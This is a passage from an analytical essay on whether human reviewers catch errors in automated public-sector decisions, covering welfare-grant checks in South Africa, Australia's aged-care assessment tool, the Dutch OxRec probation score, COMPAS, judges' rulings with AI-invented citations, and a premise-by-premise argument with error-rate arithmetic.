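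According to Gaffley, one criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. But a deposit may be a loan, or money the applicant is holding for a relative who has no account. Writing in Daily Maverick, two lawyers for a friend of the court in the case give the example of a person who collects contributions for an aunt's funeral. The software counts the money as hers and rejects her application, and she has no opportunity to explain. The government databases caused other mistakes, because many of their records were out of date and could list a person in a job she no longer had.

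Rejected applicants could appeal only online, and the appeal repeated the same checks, a defect the High Court identified, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, according to the organisations that brought the case, 99% of appeals failed and the databases wrongly excluded people in 33% of cases. Repeating the same test on the same data will generally give the same answer, right or wrong, so the failure rate of appeals is almost no evidence of whether the original refusals were correct.

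There seems to be no reliable count of wrongful refusals. The number of SRD grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, but partly because the conditions became stricter, so the drop doesn't measure errors. About nine million people had been approved by July 2026. The claimants estimate that the online-only rule excludes roughly 14% of eligible people, and that the agency fails to pay 10% to 15% of approved recipients in any month, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

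In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared the regulations behind the online-only applications, the bank checks and the database checks unconstitutional and invalid. Judge Leonard Twala also found that parts of the design had an ulterior purpose. He wrote that the authorities had stayed within budget "by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people" (quoted in Daily Maverick, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*, 2026). If he is right, more testing would not have fixed the system, because the people running it had a financial reason to leave its errors in place.

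The government denies this and says the checks are ordinary diligence to keep out people who do not qualify. It appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The judges questioned whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks do enough to help them. The court reserved judgment.

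### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Two years after the Robodebt commission reported, Australia introduced another automated system, this time with trained professionals collecting the information. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has been mandatory since November 2025 for older people who want government-funded care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and another rates how urgently the person needs the service. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement for the purpose of subsection 583(6) of the Aged Care Act* (2025) confirms that these classification decisions are automated.

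The assessor can still influence the support plan, but only within the limits that the algorithm's result sets. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026) explains that she cannot replace a decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even if she considers it clinically inappropriate. Officials had already set out points on override in an email of 14 October 2025, marked as highly important, which is included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

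The tool's accuracy is hard to judge. The best way to build such a tool would be to assess many people, record the care they then received, and check whether it met their needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. An error of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

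Complaints exposed the problem. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were given less support than before. The department told a Senate inquiry that it had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported in July 2026. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* (2026), a page by an opposition politician, gives 989 for the first five months. If assessments continued at the previous year's pace of more than 200,000 a year, about 1% of them led to a request for review. People who cannot find out how the tool reached its result have little to base a challenge on, so the low rate of requests does not show that the other 99% of assessments were right.

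The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review and the other on independent monitoring. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he thought the department had not understood important parts of the legal rules it had set up, and perhaps still did not. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the department had also failed to verify that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

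The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). This is a problem of transfer from trial to use, because questions that work well in a trial, where an assessor can correct the result, may serve people badly once the result binds her. Anderson's findings concern a system that nobody outside the department could check and no assessor could correct. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

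The Senate passed an opposition bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool, which would have to support their professional judgment instead of replacing it. The government voted against the bill, according to The Nationals' party statement *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, and in July it had yet to pass the lower house. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee was still asking for the law to change in November. The government has offered a narrower remedy, a review route through which assessors would refer doubtful results to the department in exceptional circumstances. It expects to open this route in January 2027, but Anderson doubts it is enough.

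### What a reviewer could have caught

The five schemes failed for four main reasons, and a person checking one case at a time would have been much more likely to catch some of these problems than others.

| Cause | Where it mattered most | Could a reviewer have caught it in a single case? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or wrong rule | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch repayment demands | Often, but she could not have changed the rule |
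| Wrong data | South African grant | Yes, if she could question the applicant |
| Wrong targeting | Dutch risk classifier | No |
| No power to override | Aged-care tool | She could notice an error but not correct it |

A reviewer can spot a wrong rule if they have outside evidence and permission to use it. Anyone with the payslips of the woman in the Robodebt example would see at once that she owed nothing. The tribunal members had both the evidence and the authority, and they repeatedly reached the right answer. But review has limits, because correcting one case leaves the rule in place for everyone who doesn't appeal. Someone needed to collect the tribunal's Robodebt decisions, recognise that the members had found the same fault each time, and stop the program. The Dutch repayment rule was even harder to catch, because for years the highest court told officials that they were applying the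 law correctly.

Reviewers have the best chance of catching a mistake when it comes from wrong data. A short conversation with the applicant would usually establish whether a deposit was wages or funeral money. Without that conversation, a reviewer who has only the bank record and the database knows no more than the software had to work with. The conversations would cost money, but perhaps less than it seems, because only refusals need them. Ten minutes on each of five million refusals comes to about 830,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 500 people.

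Careful review of individual files does almost nothing to correct wrong targeting. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of all childcare claims contain a small defect, regardless of the parents' nationality, and that a classifier sends officials mainly the claims of foreign nationals. The officials find defects in 30% of the files they open. These findings are all accurate, and they make the classifier look effective. The officials never learn that the defect rate is the same in the files they did not open. To discover this, the authority also has to check a random sample of claims and compare the two groups. Amsterdam later tried to remove this kind of bias from its own welfare-fraud model.

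Missing authority is the easiest of the four faults to fix, since a change in the law would do it. It is less certain that assessors would then make better decisions. The department standardised assessments on the grounds that aged-care funding is limited and similar people should receive similar support, and assessors who are free to depart from the tool may well treat similar people differently. But an assessor who has visited someone at home knows things that no form records. Nobody has measured which matters more here. The government has commissioned an independent review of the tool, due in the first half of 2027. Reviewers could investigate this by having clinicians assess a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result, then comparing both results with the care those people turn out to need.

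## Failures in courts and probation services

In criminal justice, a probation officer signs the advice that a judge reads, and the judge signs the sentence. These officials were in place during all the failures described below. The best-documented case is OxRec, a risk score that the Dutch probation service used for about seven years with two of its formulas swapped. Nobody noticed until the national justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the program code. It published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* in February 2026.

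### How OxRec feeds a probation report

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. They might recommend treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. An officer first collects information on nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money and addiction. She then enters 13 facts, such as age, sex, income and drug misuse, into software called OxRec. It estimates the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, for any offence and for violent offences.

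It also classes the risk of general reoffending as low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above that. For violence, the thresholds are 10% and 30%. The officer writes up the results in a report that goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl.

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method that gives each characteristic a number, called a coefficient, for how strongly it is associated with the rate of reoffending. To score a person, the software adds up the coefficients that apply and converts the total into a probability.

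The probation service had the developers validate the formula before adopting it in 2018. The developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011–12 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They therefore recalibrated it, lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same factor so that the average matched the observed rate. The service then put the formula into its own software.

### Errors in the software and the formula

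In the most serious software error, the service's program swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for people who had been detained on people who had not, and vice versa. Its risk estimates were therefore too low for people who had been detained and too high for everyone else.

A second error partly hid the first. The program classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people got the formula for detainees, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would therefore have given them the wrong formula. The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's response to the findings (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The ministry mentions "some adjustments" but does not specify whether they included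 the six-month rule.

The third error was a wrong coefficient for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published formula for general reoffending. In a standard Cox model, the correct value multiplies a drug user's rate of reoffending by about 1.77 and the wrong one by about 1.67. This error alone would lower a drug user's score from 51% to 49%, which is enough to move him from high to medium risk.

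The service also left out two of the original variables. One was migration background, because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity, which the Dutch constitution forbids. The software instead gave everyone 30.75% of the coefficient for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The other was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the Dutch validation had no data. The software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low, and an officer who knew about the illness could not enter it.

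Filling in an average is reasonable for estimating the risk of a whole population, but it gives the wrong answer for nearly every individual. The Inspectorate explains that removing a variable properly requires retraining the model, because each coefficient depends on the others. The service never retrained OxRec, though it could have used the data it had collected since 2018.

Even a perfect copy of the formula would have had the wrong inputs, because 11 of the 13 variables were defined differently from those in the Swedish original. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's own children, so the software scored unpaid volunteers with the coefficient that the researchers had estimated for people with paid work.

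The Dutch validation had already found that OxRec predicted less well in the Netherlands (AUC 0.68) than in Sweden (0.75). The researchers thought the changed definitions and differences between the two populations might have contributed. Recalibration could not raise the AUC, because lowering everyone's risk by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

In the Dutch version of OxRec, the relative importance of age, drugs or employment still came from data on people who were in Swedish prisons up to 25 years ago. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputes that it relies on old Swedish data. He told NL Times that the developers had revised and adapted the model for the Dutch population (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026). The revision changed only the overall level of risk.

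Fazel also pointed out that the flawed predictions came from errors in the local software, and that the original developers were not involved. The validation had tested a formula on a research dataset, and nobody adequately checked that the software reproduced the formula. Calculating scores by hand for a few people, some detained and some not, would probably have exposed the swap.

### Why the estimates of the damage differ

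The Inspectorate estimated the effect by simulating every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the correct formula and once as the service's software did. The software's predicted probability was never exactly right, but the error was often too small to change the risk category.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
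|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the combinations therefore got the wrong category for general reoffending. The software underestimated this risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and overestimated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Swapping the formulas for detained and non-detained people affected violence scores less, because the two formulas are more alike for violence.

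Fazel considers this an overstatement. He and his colleagues used simulated data for 100,000 people and found that predicted risk differed by about 1 percent on average, which presumably means one percentage point. NL Times quotes him but does not report how they simulated these people, which errors they included or which kind of reoffending they examined.

The two estimates measure different things, so both could be correct. The average error can be small even when many people change category, particularly if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The Inspectorate's own figures for general reoffending imply that the average size of the error is about 5 points, but only about 2 points if overestimates offset underestimates. For violence, the average size of the error is about 0.9 points, close to Fazel's figure.

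The simulated populations probably matter more. The Inspectorate's report doesn't mention weighting the combinations by how common they are among real people. If every combination counted once, half of the simulated people had a severe mental illness, whereas Fazel puts the share in comparable samples at no more than 3%. The software always scored this group too low, so overrepresenting them would make the underestimation look worse than it is.

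The same applies to detention. OxRec has four categories for length of detention, and the swap made scores too low in the three that cover six months or more. But many suspects in the real caseload have not been to prison, and the swap made their scores too high. Overestimates may well have been more common in practice than in the table.

The simulation compares the software with the full original formula, so it also seems to count the missing migration variable as an error, even though the service could not lawfully have used it. In the other direction, the 21% figure leaves out the effect of the 11 changed definitions, because both calculations started from the same inputs. Neither estimate compares the scores with what people went on to do.

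The 21% is best read as a measure of how badly the software distorted the formula across its whole range. Dutch ministers and members of parliament have treated it as a share of cases, which the simulation cannot support. Multiplying it by the number of uses would give about 9,000 wrong categories a year, but the real number could be much lower or higher. Running the stored answers from real cases through a corrected program would show how many were wrong.

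Even if Fazel is right about the average, the errors could matter to individuals. Three percent of OxRec's annual uses would be about 1,300 cases in which the score did not account for the person's severe mental illness.

### What probation officers did with the score

The service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and officers' final judgments matched its category in 78% of cases. It is hard to tell how much of this agreement was deference, because the Inspectorate could not establish what officers would have concluded without the score. An officer who considers the same information the formula uses, such as a person's criminal record and drug use, will often choose the same category independently, especially when there are only three.

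A Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study cited by the Inspectorate found that the OxRec score and the person's offending history had the most influence on officers' final judgments. For violence, OxRec was the most influential factor. The university nevertheless concluded that the score was not decisive. Some of the score's apparent influence may come from facts that the officer and the software both had.

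The design of the process gives better grounds for concern. OxRec was the last step before the officer's final judgment, and she had to enter her conclusion immediately after seeing the score. This creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The software also copied the percentage and category into the report automatically. She could depart from the score but had to justify doing so.

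Officers' training also encouraged them to rely on the score. They read in the written material that the score was only an aid and did not replace their judgment, but they heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. In the Dutch validation, OxRec with its formula correctly applied ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 68 times in 100, compared with the 50 expected from a coin toss. This modest improvement is hardly a reason for an experienced officer to distrust everything she has learned from interviewing someone.

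The podcast also discussed cases where OxRec rated a person as low risk but the officer thought the risk was medium. The officer could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the medium category and adjust her professional judgment accordingly. In the Inspectorate's simulation, the software's average error for general reoffending was larger than that margin.

The Inspectorate interviewed five officers about how they worked in practice. They reported giving OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and needing to think and justify less because of it. They also said it could be the deciding factor in doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score. Five people are too few to represent the service, but their accounts fit the design of the software and the training.

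A careful officer might have noticed that OxRec ignored a client's psychosis if anyone had told her how it worked, but she had little chance of noticing the swap. A score of 34% looks as plausible as the correct 39%, and the software did not show which factors had contributed most to the score. Officers also often never learn whether the people they advise on reoffend, so they could not learn from experience that the scores were wrong. Partly for this reason, the service used OxRec to give officers feedback on their own judgments, which meant they were checking those judgments against a faulty tool.

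The probation service also uses three scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no faults in their basic calculations, and final judgments agreed with them even more often, in 82.1% of cases. But their risk categories differ from OxRec's. "High" starts at a 19.6% risk of reoffending on STATIC-99R, one of the three scores, compared with 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. The software shows no percentage for the three scores, so an officer who uses both tools could easily misread one of them. The manuals also require a combined result when officers use more than one of the three scores, but the software does not calculate it.

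### The pause, and the effects nobody studied

The Inspectorate did not study how OxRec affected officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. It did find 97 published judgments that referred to OxRec's estimates, so the scores reached the courtroom. The total is unknown because Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, and a reference does not prove that the score changed the sentence. In an internal memo, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), officials at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledged that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

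The government told the lower house of parliament that the effects cannot be reconstructed, because advice always rests on a human judgment that nobody can recreate afterwards (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026)). This is true of any individual case, but it does not rule out all investigation. If the service still has officers' answers, it could count the real people whose category was wrong and check whether officers departed from the score more often in those cases than when the category was right. That would show whether human review was catching some of the errors.

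Another member asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier sentence because of an algorithm. The government answered that it did not, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). This offers little reassurance, because the government also maintains that it cannot trace the effect of the errors on sentences.

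The Inspectorate told the ministry and the probation service about its preliminary findings in mid-2025. The service kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The government attributed the delay to the need to prepare new working arrangements for many staff. At the earlier rate, officers would have used the score roughly 25,000 more times in those seven months, although the swap was corrected for part of that period.

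Officers now write their advice without OxRec, with safeguards such as a second reader or peer review. The service wants to bring the score back once it has checked the software completely and made the other improvements. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system that has until August 2030 to comply with the AI Act. The probation service had maintained that OxRec was not AI, because it did not continuously learn.

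### COMPAS, *Loomis* and error rates by race

The best-known court case about a risk score is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that owned COMPAS kept its method secret.

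The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers about himself that had gone into COMPAS and that the judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. As with OxRec, nobody could test the judge's claim. The court did require reports containing COMPAS scores to carry a warning to judges about the tool's limitations, including its secret method and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin. Such a warning may make a judge more cautious in general, but she cannot tell from it which defendant's score is wrong.

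The same year, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a medium or high rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Of those given such a rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

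Both descriptions were accurate. They conflict because the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of people in each group with a recorded new offence. An invented example shows why. A score puts people in a low band, where 20% reoffend, or a high band, where 60% do. Each group has 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high band | 75 | 25 |
| Reoffenders in total | 50 | 30 |
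| Non-reoffenders in the high band | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders in the low band | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high score as a similar person in group B. The general relationship, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used to explain the dispute, is:

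false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the group's base rate and *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If *v* is the same for two groups and *p* differs, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. A court could use different thresholds for the two groups to bring some error rates closer together, but then it would treat people with the same score differently because of their group. The court has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. The base rates themselves may also be biased, because arrests record police activity as well as crime.

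Nobody has published the equivalent figures for OxRec. In 2020 the Dutch law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the tool's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that the score changed the predicted probabilities by only 0–2% on average. If so, removing it would reduce accuracy only slightly. The Inspectorate found that OxRec's income variable could also act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination, but has now promised to examine both variables before it uses OxRec again.

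### Rulings with invented authorities

A language model can cause a different kind of failure in court by citing cases that do not exist. Much of the attention has gone to lawyers who file such citations, but the citations have also appeared in court decisions.

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, both judges attributed the mistakes to staff using AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used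 Perplexity. They also wrote that the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual checks.

The rule against delegating a judgment did not prevent the errors, since each ruling was formally the judge's own. The lawyers in the case found them because they had a strong incentive to look and could compare the text with public sources. A defendant with a wrong OxRec score has the same incentive, but neither he nor his lawyer could have found the swapped formulas by reading the probation report.

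Arbitration offers fewer chances to correct errors, because the parties usually cannot appeal and courts review awards only on limited grounds. In 2026, however, a Quebec court set aside an arbitral award that contained invented legal authorities.

A reader can show that a case cited in a ruling does not exist, but can seldom prove how it got there without an admission from the judge. The judge may have used AI, copied the reference from a lawyer's written argument, or got a citation wrong. Neals and Wingate named the software only after Grassley had asked them for an explanation. In the South African case *FJL v TGO* in July 2026, Justice Opperman commented on invented authorities but made no finding that anyone had used AI.

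Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. This should catch nearly every invented case. It will be less effective when the draft misdescribes a real case, because someone then has to read the printout to notice the error.

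## The argument for human review, premise by premise

Dutch probation officers did not notice OxRec's swapped formulas, and staff in Michigan took part in fraud findings that their agency later withdrew. The usual argument for having a person check a decision aid is nonetheless that she will catch its mistakes. It needs five premises:

1. The system makes errors.
2. The reviewer has information that the system lacks.
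3. The reviewer notices the errors.
4. The reviewer has the power and time to act on what she notices.
5. Her overrides do more good than harm.

If one of these fails, review may still be worth having for other reasons, but it probably won't make decisions more accurate.

### Objections and replies

Nobody seriously denies that decision aids make errors, but some critics of human review object that people make more. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the fullest attack on the idea that people are entitled to a human decision-maker, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues that where either a person or a machine-learning tool could do the task, the tool will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than most people would. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite considerable evidence that automation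 works in high-stakes fields. But a good average across many tools does not show that the one an agency has bought is accurate, and Huq himself considers many of the tools that governments now use highly flawed. The objection still matters because a reviewer of a very accurate system has few errors to correct and many chances to replace a correct output with a wrong one.

The argument that a human reviewer can consider information the program lacks often starts with the story of Catherine Taylor, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq replies that the law often specifies the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, so nothing else the applicant says makes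 a difference. If the program is missing a relevant fact, he thinks the agency should add it to the data instead of correcting one case at a time.

Huq's point about fixed rules overlooks that even a short list of facts has to be accurate. Some of South Africa's rejected grant applicants needed to explain that the money in their accounts was not income. Repairing the data is a better answer, but the agency has to want to do it, and Huq concedes that agencies may have financial reasons to leave bad records alone. The premise is also stronger than the argument needs, since a reviewer with exactly the same facts might apply the law better than the program does.

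Whether reviewers notice errors is much more doubtful. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own. In the studies Green collects, explanations of the output don't reliably help and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

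This is a strong objection to reviewing predictions. It is weaker for errors that a reviewer can check against a document, such as a wrong wage record or an invented citation, because she doesn't have to predict anything. Green also cites one exception to the trend, a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. He also considers it promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the output.

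A reviewer can have the power to reject a tool's recommendation but too little time to assess it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for ruling on a disputed unemployment claim from three hours to five minutes. A tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend an outcome. A referee who agreed would sign the decision, while one who disagreed would revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee would have full power to disagree, but five minutes is too short to read a long transcript, and agreeing would be quicker and avoid an investigation.

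An agency could fix this by spending some of the time it saves on review. If Nevada allowed an hour for each case, it would still save two of the original three hours. Huq objects that extra procedure always takes resources, and he considers a less demanding arrangement in which only people who narrowly missed the threshold could appeal to a person. He doubts it would work, because wealth and education are probably better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. This is a good objection to relying on appeals, but the agency could avoid it by reviewing all borderline refusals without waiting for appeals.

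Huq and Green both cite studies in which officials who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. These studies judge an override by whether the person reoffended. But a judge who releases a high-risk defendant because he is dying may not be disputing the prediction, so it is a mistake to count her decision as a failed forecast. The studies are stronger evidence against overrides by officials who think they can predict better than the score.

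### When review lowers the error rate

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as grant or refuse, only one of which is right. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. After review, the errors she missed make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the errors she introduced make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The new error rate is therefore:

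*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*. Rearranging gives the condition:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

Put another way, more than half of her overrides must be right.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, so 500 outputs are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer who catches half the errors corrects 250. If she also overrides 5% of the correct outputs, she adds 475 new errors, and the total rises from 500 to 725, or 7.25%. If she overrides only 1% of the correct outputs, she adds 95, and the error rate falls to 3.45%. Whether her review reduces errors therefore depends on how often she overrides correct outputs, which agencies seldom ask about.

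The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it:

| System's error rate | *d* / *f* must exceed | Highest tolerable *f* if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |

MiDAS is at the other extreme. The state withdrew 93% of the automatic fraud findings it re-examined. If all the withdrawn findings were wrong, an official who decided each case by coin toss would have cut the error rate to 50%.

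This may partly explain a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across more than 100 studies, as reported in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). Combining a person with an AI tended to give worse results than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but tended to bring gains when the person was better.

The arithmetic also creates a problem for regulators who infer rubber-stamping from a high rate of agreement. According to Green, European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But a perfect reviewer of a system with a 5% error rate would agree with it 95% of the time. If her employer required her to override 10% of cases, she would overturn as many correct outputs as wrong ones, and the error rate would stay at 5%.

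The condition applies only to yes-or-no decisions, because the opposite of a wrong answer is then always right. Australia's aged-care tool chooses among eight funding levels. An assessor with the power to override it might correctly see that level three is too low, but then choose level six when the right answer was four. For decisions like this, *d* has to mean the share of errors that the assessor both notices and replaces with the right answer.

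The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that the 10,000 outputs in the example are all refusals, and that a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does ten. The system alone then causes 5,000 units of harm. The reviewer who raises the error rate to 7.25% reduces the harm to 2,975 units, because she corrects some wrongful refusals and the errors she adds are wrongful payments, which are less harmful. Huq warns against assuming that these payments are harmless, since the money might have gone to someone in greater need. In a bail case, mistakenly releasing a dangerous defendant could lead to a serious violent crime.

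An overall error rate can also hide what happens to a minority. Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors fall on a group of 1,000 people, and the other 200 on the remaining 9,000. The reviewer catches 180 of the errors in the larger group but only 70 in the smaller one, perhaps because she knows less about their lives. She also overrides 1% of the correct outputs in both groups. The overall error rate falls to 3.45%, as before. It falls from 2.2% to 1.2% in the larger group, and from 30% to 23.7% in the smaller one. Both groups suffer fewer errors, but the error rate in the smaller group rises from about 14 times that in the larger group to about 20 times.

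### Being heard

Someone might reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person were no more accurate than the software. Huq discusses the view that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that refusing them the chance denies their worth. A practical argument, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, is that people who feel officials treated them fairly are more willing to obey the law afterwards. Other researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this claim.

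Huq is unconvinced by either version. He points out that appearing before an official can be humiliating, especially in a welfare office or criminal court, where she ranks people quickly and may dislike the person in front of her. A machine does not judge anyone's character. He adds that another program may be better than an official at explaining how an algorithm reached its result. The remaining preference for a human decision-maker might be little more than aesthetic, and the next generation may not share it.

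These are good objections to a right to have a human being present, but weaker objections to a right to be heard by someone who can ask a further question, see why an unexpected fact matters, and change the result. The South African applicant with the funeral money needed someone like this. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Such a right would also partly address Huq's worry about humiliation, because a person who preferred to deal only with the machine would not have to use it.

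### Individual treatment and mercy

Many people feel that the state should judge them on their own conduct, not on statistics about people like them. Huq answers that a program can take individual facts into account, and that human officials generalise all the time. He finds a narrower argument more persuasive, and explains it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, can sensibly bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour.

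The owner's kind of evidence is good enough for predictions but less suitable for blaming someone for a past act, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what they did gives them no reason to behave well. Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, since governments mostly use machine learning for prediction. But this problem does count against systems such as MiDAS, which inferred past fraud from mismatched records. Having an official review the same mismatch would not have supplied evidence of what the person had done.

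Mercy is harder for a program to provide, because someone has to list every ground for it in advance. Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without having a right to receive it. The common-law rule that officials must be willing to consider an exceptional case already works this way.

### An answerable official

A person who signs a decision can be made to explain it and can face consequences if it was indefensible. This accountability has value even if she catches no errors, but only if she knows enough about the case to give the real reasons for the decision, so a Nevada referee who had spent five minutes on a case would be accountable mostly in name.

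Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, stress that regulators may expect the person in the loop to play many roles. An agency that wants someone to take responsibility should probably choose a senior official with the power to withdraw the system, while one that wants to catch wrong records needs someone with time to telephone claimants. Crootof and colleagues also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process, assuming that the person will do well whatever the machine does badly.

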